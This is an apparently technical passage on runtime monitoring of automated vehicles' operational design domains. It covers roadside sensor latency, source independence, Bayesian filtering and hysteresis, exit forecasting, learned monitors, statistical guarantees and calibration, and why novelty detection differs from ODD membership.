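In *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that could supply the data, with 14 units on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada, each carrying a lidar and two cameras. For selected conflicts at a roundabout, they measured how completely the system detected critical road users, which was 33 to 46 percent in the hardest cases with the vehicle's sensors alone, and 86 to 100 percent with the roadside units added. The vehicle drove only in clear weather, so the improvement comes from seeing around obstructions, and the tests do not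 show how much the units would help in fog.

The detections took on average about 52 ms to compute and 32 ms to transmit. A car at 20 m/s moves 1.7 m in that time, so the system attaches a time to each detection and corrects for movement. The server must also decide how long to wait for all the units. If the delay of unit i is normally distributed with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the probability that every message arrives within a time T is

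P = Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁) × … × Φ((T − μₙ)/σₙ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For eight units with the delays measured in snow at busy hours, a wait of three standard deviations beyond the mean, or 71 ms, should collect all the messages 98.9 percent of the time.

The real delays had a longer tail, with about 0.8 percent of messages taking more than 60 ms and 0.4 percent more than 100 ms. If the units' delays are independent, all eight messages arrive within 71 ms only 94 to 97 percent of the time. At ten updates a second, at least one message would miss that limit every few seconds, so the monitor must not treat a missing message as proof that the road is empty.

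Simulations often leave out the problems of real off-board data. *VAST* (2026) tests driving software with and without such data, but it takes exact positions from the simulator and omits network delay, lost messages and outdated information.

### How independent the second source is

Off-board sources share fewer components with the car, but they are exposed to the same weather. Kulmala and colleagues recommend 99 percent availability, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year. Suppose a region has 175 hours of dangerous weather a year. If outages occur at random, they affect fewer than 2 of those hours. If storms cause half of the outage time, the source is unavailable for about 44 of the 175 hours, a quarter of the time when the car most needs it.

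Ordinary bad weather had little effect on the mobile network in Waterloo. Average delays were almost the same in clear weather, rain and snow, although at busy times the share of messages that took over 100 ms rose from 0.16 percent in clear weather to 0.42 percent in snow. These measurements do not cover a storm that cuts the power or damages masts.

The roadside sensors did worse because freezing rain coated them with ice, which blurred the camera images and blocked some of the lidar beams, just as it would on a car. The contractor in Norway also said weather stations are unstable in particularly harsh weather, and usually posts an employee at the mountain pass to watch the road.

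A fleet can have a weakness that doesn't show up in any single car. In the US friction trial, data unexpectedly disappeared when roads became slippery. The supplier had tuned its confidence filter for two-wheel drive, but nearly all the cars had all-wheel drive, so the filter discarded most of their measurements. A correction quadrupled the coverage on slippery roads.

Identical robotaxis would share this kind of error, so if one car's software mistakes wet ice for water, a hundred reports of good grip from the same model add little to the first. Sweden's approach of combining and weighting data from different manufacturers should reduce the problem. Some gaps will remain, because the data also depends on the type of traffic. The US signal was weakest on a Utah road with many commercial vehicles, possibly because the data came from private cars.

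Remote operators are the least independent source when they rely on the car's cameras. An operator may recognize that the software has mistaken a muddy lens for fog, but cannot see a pedestrian hidden by real fog. Sending images also uses network capacity. When Ning and colleagues sent two compressed images per unit, the average delay was 2.2 seconds and 64 percent of the data packets were lost. A remote operator's video would use stronger compression and fewer cameras, but at 20 m/s a car would travel 44 m during the same delay. Operators can contribute more independent evidence from roadside cameras and reports from other fleets.

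### Silence and false reports

Some channels send a message only when there is a hazard, so when no message arrives, the car cannot tell whether the road is safe or the connection is broken. A channel that regularly reports current conditions avoids this problem, provided that each message includes the time of measurement. Without that time, the car could mistake an old reading repeated by a frozen feed for a new one. Possenti and colleagues list frozen frames among the faults that corrupt sensor data before the software combines it, and weather data can fail in the same way.

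Kulmala and colleagues recommend updating weather data at least every 20 minutes. The example car travels 24 km in that time, so it needs a separate signal every few seconds to confirm that the connection works.

If the connection works but no data arrive for a stretch of road, their absence can be a warning. Suppose the service has data for 80 percent of sections with good grip but only 20 percent of slippery ones. Slippery sections are then four times as likely to lack data, so missing data raise a 10 percent chance of slipperiness to about 31 percent. The US service sensibly marks low coverage in white instead of green.

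When the whole channel stops delivering data, the car should treat this as a loss of evidence and give the channel's last report less weight as it ages. The car may continue if its own sensors are enough to show that it is inside its ODD. If the developer's safety argument depends on the channel, the ODD should require a working connection, and a car that loses the connection has then left its ODD, even in perfect weather.

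Certificates only partly protect against false reports. The shared European security system that Kulmala and colleagues recommend uses them to let the car verify who sent a message. This stops an outsider from posing as a weather station, but a certified car with a faulty sensor, or one that an attacker controls, can still send a false report. For exchanging data, Kulmala and colleagues favor a neutral organization that all parties trust.

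A false warning of ice delays the trip, while a false report of good grip could cause a crash. The car can therefore slow down after a single credible warning, but it should not let a favorable report override signs of danger from its own sensors. This rule would let an attacker slow a whole fleet with false ice warnings, so an operator should look for a second, independent source before suspending service. If 24 connected cars use the road each hour, the next one passes after 2.5 minutes on average, though it may not brake hard enough to confirm the report.

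Filtering out false warnings can also hide real ones. In the US trial, averaging over 60 minutes removed a brief red signal that probably came from a car on the shoulder. The same averaging would weaken the first reports of ice that formed in the last ten minutes, because it combines them with 50 minutes of readings from before the road froze.

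## Estimating membership and predicting exit

The example car may now have a visibility estimate from its camera, a lower bound on grip from its last firm stop and a fog report from a weather station. The ODD monitor has to combine these into a single estimate of whether the car is inside its ODD. The simplest way is to compare each value with its limit and treat the car as inside only if every value passes.

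### Checking each limit separately

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind, built at the German Aerospace Center for a drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network searches images from the drone's camera for people on the landing pad, and the drone must not land if anyone is there. The network's ODD is narrower than the range of conditions in which the drone may fly.

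| Attribute | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

One monitor checks altitude, speed and angle using navigation sensors, so a dirty lens does not affect it. A second monitor measures the brightness, saturation, contrast and edges in each image. The system treats the network's output as trustworthy only if the conditions pass both monitors' checks.

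The team made twelve flights, some of them deliberately outside the ODD's limits. On all but the first, mannequins on the ground stood in for people. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labeled a random sample of 587. Across the whole sample, 74 percent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 percent of the mannequins. Inside the ODD, these figures rose to 96 and 87 percent. The limits therefore separate good performance from poor, although the network still missed 13 percent of the mannequins inside the ODD.

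On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and contrast barely changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images, so a simple minimum threshold on that measure would have caught the blur.

The study does not compare the monitor's readings with those of a reference instrument, so it does not show how often the monitor misjudges membership. Altitude and speed are much easier to measure than fog or grip. For the example car, separate threshold checks have three weaknesses.

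Noisy estimates can make the monitor's output unstable near a limit. Suppose the domain requires at least 150 m of visibility, the true visibility stays at 160 m, and the car gets one independent estimate per second with a standard deviation of 15 m. About a quarter of the estimates fall below 150 m, and the monitor's output switches between "inside" and "outside" about 22 times a minute.

Missing values are another problem. After a long drive at a steady speed, for example, the car has no recent measurement of grip. If the monitor counts the missing value as a pass, the car can drive onto ice without an effective grip check, but if it counts the value as a failure, the car has to stop even on a dry road.

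Attributes can also interact. The example car fails the check with 149 m of visibility and enough grip to brake at 8 m/s², although it could stop in 45 m. It passes with 151 m of visibility and enough grip to brake at 4.05 m/s², although it needs 69 m to stop. In the drone study, the flights planned within the network's limits all used 5 m/s, a vertical camera and altitudes of 20 to 40 m. A flight at 50 m and 10 m/s with the camera tilted by 10° would also pass every check, but the planned flights provide little evidence about it. Because of such interactions, the European aviation regulator's definition of an ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on another.

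### From an alarm to a probability

A probability can express how close a reading is to the limit and how reliable the sensor is. Suppose the car is outside its ODD 1 percent of the time. A detector raises an alarm in 95 percent of the cases where the car is outside and in 2 percent of those where it is inside. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of being outside after one alarm is

P(outside | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32.

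Suppose a car checks 10,000 times whether it is inside its operational design domain (ODD), and it is outside in 100 of those checks. A detector that catches 95% of the outside cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of the inside cases will raise 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Only 95 of the 293 alarms are correct, because the car is rarely outside its ODD.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. The odds of being outside start at 1 to 99, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. A second independent alarm from a detector with the same error rates therefore raises the probability to about 96 percent. If the second detector just copies the first, its alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 32 percent.

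Real detectors often fall between these cases because they share a lens, a network or training data. Suppose the second detector copies the first with probability c and otherwise works independently. Its alarm then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.95(1 − c)) / (c + 0.02(1 − c)).

| How often the second detector copies the first | Probability of being outside after two alarms |
|---|---|
| Never | 96% |
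| 10 percent of the time | 80% |
| Half the time | 48% |
| Always | 32% |

Even occasional copying removes much of the benefit. A developer who assumes independence would report 96 percent in every row.

The probability after an alarm also depends on the probability before it. If a weather station's fog report has already raised the probability of being outside the domain to 20 percent, a single alarm from the car raises it to 92 percent. A missing measurement leaves the probability unchanged, unless its absence is itself evidence.

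The monitor must also combine its estimates for the individual attributes, because the car is inside its ODD only if all of them are within their limits. Small doubts about many attributes can add up to a large one. If visibility and grip each have a 90 percent probability of being acceptable, the probability that both are acceptable is between 80 and 90 percent, depending on how they are related. With ten attributes at 99 percent each, the range is 90 to 99 percent.

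### Readings over time

Conditions usually last longer than one reading, and a filter uses this. Let π be the probability that the car is outside its ODD. If the car leaves its ODD with probability a in any second, and returns with probability b, the filter first predicts

π⁻ = (1 − b)π + a(1 − π).

It then converts π⁻ to odds and multiplies them by 47.5 after an alarm, or by 0.05/0.98 ≈ 0.051 after a reading without one. This example uses a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, so the car is outside about 1 percent of the time, and each period outside lasts 100 seconds on average. The table starts after a long period without alarms.

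| Latest reading, one per second | Probability of being outside |
|---|---|
| No alarm for a long time | 0.0005% |
| Alarm | 0.5% |
| Alarm | 19% |
| Alarm | 92% |
| No alarm | 34% |
| No alarm | 2.5% |

With the filter, a single alarm gives a probability of only 0.5 percent that the car is outside its ODD, instead of 32 percent, because the earlier quiet readings are evidence that the car was inside a second ago. The probability reaches 92 percent only if the alarm persists. The third alarm comes two seconds after the first, by which time the car has traveled 40 m.

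This calculation assumes that false alarms in successive seconds are independent. If low sun causes false alarms for ten seconds in a row, the filter will count one error as ten pieces of evidence and put the probability that the car has left its ODD close to 1. A developer can reduce the problem by adding another state to the filter, in which the car is inside its ODD but something is causing repeated false alarms.

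The monitor's output can still flicker if it depends on one threshold. Hysteresis sets a stricter limit for returning to the ODD than for leaving it. In the example with a true visibility of 160 m, a monitor that reports an exit below 150 m and a return only above 180 m changes its output about 8 times a minute instead of 22. If it also requires three estimates in a row above 180 m, it takes 24 minutes on average to report a return.

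The car is inside its ODD for all of those 24 minutes, so hysteresis reduces automated driving time. The delay shrinks quickly as conditions improve, and at a true visibility of 200 m the same rule takes less than 4 seconds on average. For aircraft, Torens and colleagues raise the stricter possibility of keeping a learned component switched off once it has left its ODD. This prevents flicker completely, but a short excursion could disable the component for the rest of the flight.

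### Forecasting an exit

A filter estimates present conditions, but the example car needs 70 m to stop before a boundary, which is 3.5 seconds of driving at 20 m/s. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, therefore calculate the probability that conditions k steps ahead will violate the ODD:

Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ).

Here G is the set of measurements the ODD restricts, 𝒢 is the range of permitted values, and Dₜ is all the data up to time t. In the simplest model, an underlying condition F changes at random and the car measures it with noise:

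Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ, Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ.

W is the random change in each step and V is the measurement noise. Ríos Insua and colleagues give ten half-second steps as a typical horizon, during which the example car travels 100 m.

Suppose the car estimates visibility at 180 m with a standard deviation of 8 m, and the change in visibility at each step has a standard deviation of 6 m. After ten steps, the standard deviation has grown to √(8² + 10 × 6²) ≈ 20.6 m, and the probability that visibility is below 150 m is about 7 percent.

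The published formula forecasts the measurement G instead of the condition F. With measurement noise of 15 m, forecasting G raises the result to 12 percent. The example car's ODD concerns actual visibility, so its developer should forecast F.

The simple model also leaves out trends. If visibility has been falling by 5 m per second and keeps falling at that rate, the expected value after five seconds is 155 m and the probability of an exit rises to about 40 percent. These figures describe conditions at the end of the five seconds. The probability that visibility drops below 150 m at some point during those five seconds is higher, by up to a factor of two in the model without a trend. The difference matters if the fog bank is short.

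Ríos Insua and colleagues set two thresholds for the forecast. The system issues a standard warning above the lower threshold and a critical warning above the higher one. With thresholds of 5 and 30 percent, the example car's forecast of 7 percent would trigger a standard warning and the forecast of 40 percent a critical one. The right thresholds depend on the drawbacks of each response. The system can also warn when a new measurement was very unlikely under the previous forecast, which helps when conditions change abruptly.

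The method is for cars with a driver. After a critical warning, the system compares the expected results of automated and manual driving over the next few steps. If manual driving has the better expected result, the system asks the driver to take over. Otherwise, it makes an emergency stop.

The test used a simplified version, without the emergency stop, on a simulated road made of cells, some of which contained rocks or puddles. The car could detect a puddle only one cell ahead. When it detected one, the cell after that had a 40 percent chance of containing another, which was above the 25 percent alarm threshold. The car had to learn these probabilities as it drove.

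In 1,000 simulated trips, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. Skids and crashes fell substantially when new thresholds put the driver in control less often. Predicting an exit therefore improves safety only if the response is safer than carrying on.

### Learning the boundary from simulated runs

Forecasting still requires somebody to write down the limits. For a system built on a neural network, engineers may know what counts as safe behavior without knowing which conditions cause the network to fail. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn those conditions from simulations:

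1. Describe the environment as a probability distribution over weather, time of day, positions and other features, and draw conditions from it at random.
2. Simulate the complete system in each set of conditions and record whether it meets its safety requirement.
3. Keep only quantities that the real system can measure reliably while it operates.
4. Cut each run into short windows and label each window by whether the system stays safe a few steps later.
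5. Resolve conflicts between identical windows with different labels, for example by labeling them all unsafe.
6. Fit a monitor, such as a decision tree, that predicts the label from the window.
7. Run the system with and without the monitor, collect false alarms and misses as counterexamples, and use them to refine the monitor.

The final step tests whether the monitor conforms to the ideal one, which would raise an alarm exactly when the system is about to become unsafe. The cycle repeats until the error rate is acceptable.

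Cluitmans (2025) formally defines domain membership in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*. A history of observations σ belongs to the domain if every run that could have produced σ stays safe for the next d steps, however it continues. This definition is so strict that, as Cluitmans points out, the ideal monitor must raise an alarm even if only 0.1 percent of the possible continuations become unsafe.

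The learned domain differs from a written ODD. A car can drive safely outside its specification, so a monitor trained only on safety might correctly predict no failure and still miss the exit. To detect exits from the written ODD, the developer would have to label the simulated windows by whether Spec(c) is true.

Torfah and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline. The safety requirement was that the aircraft come within 2.5 m of the centerline within 10 seconds and stay there.

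The team ran 500 simulations. They labeled a moment as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the 10 steps after a prediction horizon of 5 steps. They kept the camera images out of the monitor's inputs, which avoids one source of common-cause failure. They also weighted the errors so that the tree raised more false alarms but missed fewer dangerous situations.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations with this monitor active, near markings where black skid marks covered the centerline. A second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last ten steps. It switched to a stand-in for manual control after ten steps on the marks, and the aircraft returned to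 the center.

The second result shows that more training data would not have been enough, because none of the first monitor's inputs revealed the skid marks. Torfah and colleagues illustrate both monitors with example runs but do not report error rates.

Cluitmans measured such rates in a simpler driving simulation, where a car had to avoid a parked car. The monitor predicted collisions one second ahead from five steps of distances, steering angle and closing speeds, and the car braked at every alarm. The experiment ran for 50 rounds, each adding 2,000 simulated runs.

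When one feature showed whether both cars were in the same lane, the tree needed only one split and there were no collisions. Without that feature, the collision rate dropped to almost zero after about 20 rounds. In the hardest scenario, where the car pulled out from behind the parked one, there were few collisions, but in some later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run. Cluitmans judges that the monitor was better near the start. More rounds of counterexamples can therefore make a monitor less useful.

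A one-second horizon would also be too short for the example car, which needs at least 3.5 seconds.

### What the guarantee covers

A learned monitor of this kind can come with a statistical guarantee known as "probably approximately correct". With enough training data, the monitor will very probably be right about most situations drawn from the same distribution. For one finished monitor tested on n new, independent runs, a standard bound states that with probability 1 − δ the measured error rate is within

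√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true rate. For 500 runs and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 6 percentage points. If the developer used the same 500 runs to choose the best of a million candidate trees, the margin would be 13 points. Windows cut from one run are not independent, so n has to count runs.

The guarantee concerns the average error, which can hide missed exits. If the car leaves its ODD in 1 percent of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 1 percent. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the opposite extreme, a monitor so restrictive that it warns on every input, which is safe but performs badly. The developer therefore needs separate bounds for misses and false alarms, and bounding misses requires many runs in which the car leaves its ODD.

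The guarantee also holds only for the simulator and the sampling distribution. The TaxiNet simulations covered 6 am to 6 pm, with rain a third of the time, so they provide no evidence about night. More generally, if D measures how far real conditions differ from simulated ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), then

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + D.

If the simulated error rate is 2 percent and D is 0.1, the real rate could be as high as 12 percent. If it rains too often in the simulator, the developer can give rainy runs less weight, but this does not help if the network responds differently to simulated rain than to real rain.

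Searching for counterexamples weakens the guarantee further, because the search favors unusual runs. Torfah and colleagues note that learning algorithms that select their own simulations usually need less data but have weaker statistical guarantees. The developer should use the search to improve the monitor and then test the finished version on new random runs.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines learning with probabilistic verification to produce monitors for models whose unobserved states change at random, as in the two-state filter above. If the developer allows an inconclusive range of risk, the method accepts more monitors as correct and finds ones that are two to five times smaller. The proof that a monitor is correct depends on the model, so it does not apply to a road where the real chance of leaving the ODD is ten times the model's value of a.

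### Checking the probabilities

A monitor's estimate of the probability that the car is outside its operational design domain is calibrated if it matches how often the car is outside. When the monitor reports 30 percent, for example, the car should be outside 30 percent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a monitor that always reports 1 percent is calibrated if the car is outside 1 percent of the time, yet it can't distinguish moments when the car is outside from moments when it is inside.

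The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell situations apart. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the reported probability that the car is outside its domain, and o is 1 if the car was outside and 0 if it was inside. Lower scores are better. Always reporting 1 percent scores 0.0099, while the single detector from the Bayesian example scores 0.0069.

A learned monitor's scores often need correcting, because developers add extra unsafe examples to the training data. If half the training windows are unsafe but only 1 percent of windows in real driving are, a score of 90 percent corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds of 1 to 99 gives a probability of about 8 percent. A car that acted on the uncorrected score would stop far too often.

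Errors in the detector's assumed rates also change this probability. If the false alarm rate is 4 percent instead of 2, the probability after one alarm falls from 32 to 19 percent. If the sensitivity is 85 percent instead of 95, the probability falls only to 30 percent. The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the sensitivity because ordinary driving inside the ODD is plentiful.

All these checks require knowing whether the car was actually outside its operational design domain, and nobody normally records this on the road. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, call monitoring particularly difficult when the true answer is unavailable during operation. The true answer is available in a simulation. Ríos Insua and colleagues set the puddle probabilities in theirs, so they could show that the car's estimates approached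 the true values.

A developer can check a forecast against what the car measures a few seconds later, but this does not reveal an error that affects both. For example, if the software converts fog density to visibility with the wrong constant, the forecast and the later measurement can agree and both be wrong. The check also fails if the car stops after a warning, because it never reaches the predicted conditions. Cluitmans had a similar problem even in simulation. Braking changed the rest of the run, so Cluitmans reported all alarms instead of false alarms. A developer can keep warnings from stopping the car by running the monitor in cars with human drivers and not letting it intervene.

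To measure the true conditions, the developer needs reference instruments beside the road or on a second vehicle. Their recordings must include moments when the monitor raised no alarm. Suppose the monitor raises alarms in 1,000 of 100,000 minutes, and the instruments confirm that the car was outside its operational design domain in 700 of those 1,000. The developer then checks a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,000 minutes without an alarm and finds no missed exits.

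With 95 percent confidence, this result shows only that the car was outside its ODD in fewer than 0.3 percent of the quiet minutes. That allows almost 300 missed minutes, so the monitor could be missing up to 30 percent of the time the car spends outside its ODD. Lowering that 30 percent limit to 5 percent would require checking about 8,000 quiet minutes and finding no misses, and more if neighboring minutes share the same weather.

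The developer can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the quiet minutes in which an independent weather station reported fog, and giving each one less weight in the total. Some of the other minutes still need checking, in case the station missed the fog too.

Closed-track tests can produce conditions near the limit much faster. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers cannot get the right alarm threshold from a formal specification alone and should find it by testing systematically around known failures and safety boundaries. For the example car, developers could repeat runs in artificial fog at visibilities from 100 to 200 m. These runs can measure the detector's error rates at each visibility, but developers still need road and weather records to estimate how often each visibility occurs.

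## Unfamiliar sensor data and conditions outside the domain are different things

A novelty detector compares each new image with a neural network's training images and raises an alarm when the new one looks too different. It needs no examples of dangerous weather and no reference instrument beside the road, but its result does not establish whether the car is inside its ODD, because an image can be unfamiliar inside the ODD or familiar outside it.

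Familiarity is a relation between an input and the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, treat an image x with correct label y as a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. ODD membership is a relation between the actual conditions c and a written specification, and it holds when Spec(c) is true.

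The familiarity of sensor data and the limits of the ODD can change independently. Engineers can make dense fog familiar by adding foggy images to the training set without changing the ODD. If they instead raise the ODD's minimum visibility from 150 m to 200 m, a road with 180 m of visibility is now outside the ODD, but its images are as familiar as before. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) add in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that an ageing sensor can change the data even when the world stays the same.

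Whether the network is right is a separate matter again. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which its output matches the true answer Ω(x):

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Suppose an ODD excludes rain and snow, and the training images include plenty of rain but no snow. All eight combinations can then occur.

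| Input | Conditions | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Inside the ODD | Finds an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day | Misses a similar pedestrian in front of a dark hedge |
| Unfamiliar | Inside the ODD | Finds a person in a dinosaur costume on a clear day | Takes the costume for a bush |
| Familiar | Outside the ODD | Finds the car ahead in rain | Misses a cyclist in the same rain |
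| Unfamiliar | Outside the ODD | Finds a truck in snow | Misses a pedestrian in snow |

Ordinary inputs inside the ODD can still be unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then has to detect people in winter clothes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as its example. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it even if the network has hardly learned to recognize it.

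Unfamiliar sensor data and conditions outside the domain are easy to confuse because bad weather often involves both. Clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets, according to *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026).

One network can also perform well enough in conditions where another does not. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness to 7,481 road images in 4,201 combinations. Of the three vehicle detectors they tested, one reached an F1 score of 0.65 in 3,007 combinations, another in 2,266 and the third in 489. The detector with the best score on the unedited images was the only one that fell short of 0.65 when the darkest setting was combined with fog of about 100 m visibility.

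### How a novelty score works

Schmidt and colleagues start from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its early layers turn an image into a grid of numerical features, and averaging each feature over the grid gives one vector, z. They store this vector for every training image. For a new image x, the novelty score is the squared distance to the 50th nearest stored vector:

n(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍₅₀₎‖².

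Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It is good at rebuilding images similar to those it trained on, so a large difference between the input image and the rebuilt one suggests that the input is unlike its training images.

Novelty scores can indicate something about performance. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) found that a detector generally did worse as feature distance grew, though they tested this only in simulation.

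The developer turns the score into an alarm by choosing a threshold, for example one that 95 percent of familiar images pass. That choice doesn't take the car's 150 m visibility limit into account. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 300/V + u, where V is the visibility in meters and u runs from 0 on a familiar street to 2 on a very unusual one. With a threshold of 3, the alarm starts at a visibility of 100 m on the familiar street, so the car gets no warning at 120 m. On the unusual street it starts at 300 m, twice the car's limit. No single threshold starts the alarm at 150 m on both streets.

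### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how many of a network's errors a monitor would catch if it flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They could simulate such a monitor because they knew which dataset each image came from. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on each pair, for a total of 54 cases. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network.

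Even with new kinds of object, which the network cannot classify correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered and manipulated images, the detector missed more of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but 80.4 percent of the same images after brightening. In an equal mix of the two, a perfect novelty detector would reject every brightened image and so catch 76 percent of the errors. However, the network classified four fifths of those rejected images correctly. If only 1 percent of the images were brightened, the same detector would catch just 3 percent of the errors. Unfamiliar conditions are also rare in ordinary driving, so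 most errors there may well happen on familiar data.

These were small images of single objects, not road scenes, so the percentages do not carry over to a car. The logical point still applies. Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. That is the right test for a monitor that protects a network, but an ODD monitor must also report exits from the ODD that cause no errors.

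### Novelty detectors in fog and rain

Schmidt and colleagues tested their scores using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as the familiar data. They used three levels of simulated fog, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m according to *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017). The middle columns of the table give the probability that a foggy image scores as more unusual than a fog-free one, where 50 percent is chance. The Lost & Found dataset shows roads with small obstacles. The last column gives the accuracy of one of the two pixel-labeling networks, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

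| Visibility | Fog recognized, Cityscapes | Fog recognized, Lost & Found | Labeling accuracy, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 88.2% | 68.5% |

Thin fog was hard to recognize but reduced the network's accuracy only slightly, which Schmidt and colleagues consider reasonable behavior for a novelty detector. They also report correlations above 0.9 between how well fog was recognized and how much accuracy the network lost. But with only three fog levels, almost any two quantities that both change steadily would correlate that well.

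The densest fog in the test is at the example car's visibility limit. The detector recognized that fog well on Cityscapes, but it also scored most images with 300 m of visibility, which is well inside the ODD, as more unusual than clear ones. The test compared fog only with clear air, so it doesn't show whether the detector can distinguish 140 m of visibility from 160 m, as the car requires. The lower figures on Lost & Found also suggest that the same fog is easier to recognize in some scenes than in others.

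The figure was 99.1 percent for simulated rain and 99.9 percent for real images of fog, rain, snow and night. It was also 99.8 percent for images of Indian roads and 99.9 percent for another driving dataset, though the team had chosen neither for its weather. The detector therefore reacted as strongly to an unfamiliar place or camera as to bad weather. If an operator expanded to a new city and added it to the ODD, the detector might keep raising alarms there even in clear weather.

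A simpler score, the network's uncertainty averaged over all pixels, did worse than chance on the real bad-weather images, reaching 45 percent with one network and 30 percent with the other.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues combine the three notions in one framework, with a type of monitor for each. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, a novelty monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, and an error monitor checks for signs of failure in the network's internal features or its output. The framework classifies each monitor by what it observes, so the feature distance of Schmidt and colleagues would count as an error monitor, even though it was designed for a different purpose.

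The test case is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The written ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft within a stated range of positions and angles. Only 64 percent of an existing set of 12,212 training images were within that range, and the researchers removed the rest before training. If they had trained the network on the full set, thousands of situations outside the ODD would have counted as familiar.

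The ODD monitor checked position and angles. The novelty monitor checked whether four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, were within their usual range in the training data. The error monitor compared the network's internal features with those recorded during correct detections. The team tested all three on 2,212 simulated images of 79 new runways. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all images.

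| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught about half of the errors and each alone caught no more than a quarter. But rejecting images at random would give 20 percent in the last column, so the ODD and novelty monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out errors. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 percent of the images to catch 48 percent of the errors.

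The ODD monitor is still useful, because its main purpose is to detect exits from the ODD. The experiment counts every correct result the monitor rejects as lost availability, but a system that has left its ODD should stop relying on the network even if the network's result is correct.

The team then added simulated fog. The written ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data, so it could not detect the fog. The novelty monitor rejected 19 percent of the original images, 40 percent of those with the lightest fog and 95 percent of those with the heaviest. The error monitor rejected only 17 percent in the heaviest fog. The novelty monitor therefore detected an ODD exit that the ODD monitor missed. In the heaviest fog, the network was right on about 70 percent of the images the novelty monitor rejected. The team counted these rejections against the monitor too, although they were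 justified under the written ODD.

### What should define a learned component's domain

Schmidt and colleagues want the training data to define what is normal for a network. They object to lists of difficult scenarios drawn up without regard to what the network has learned. They point out that one such list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Their approach can flag conditions that nobody thought to list, such as smoke from a wildfire, and it needs no limits in meters or millimeters per hour.

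The drawback is that the domain changes whenever engineers retrain the network. Schmidt and colleagues accept that once the training data include a kind of weather, it is no longer a corner case. Adding rainy images would bring rain into the domain even if the network still handled it poorly. Also, no one can use a roadside instrument to check whether a road belongs to a training distribution.

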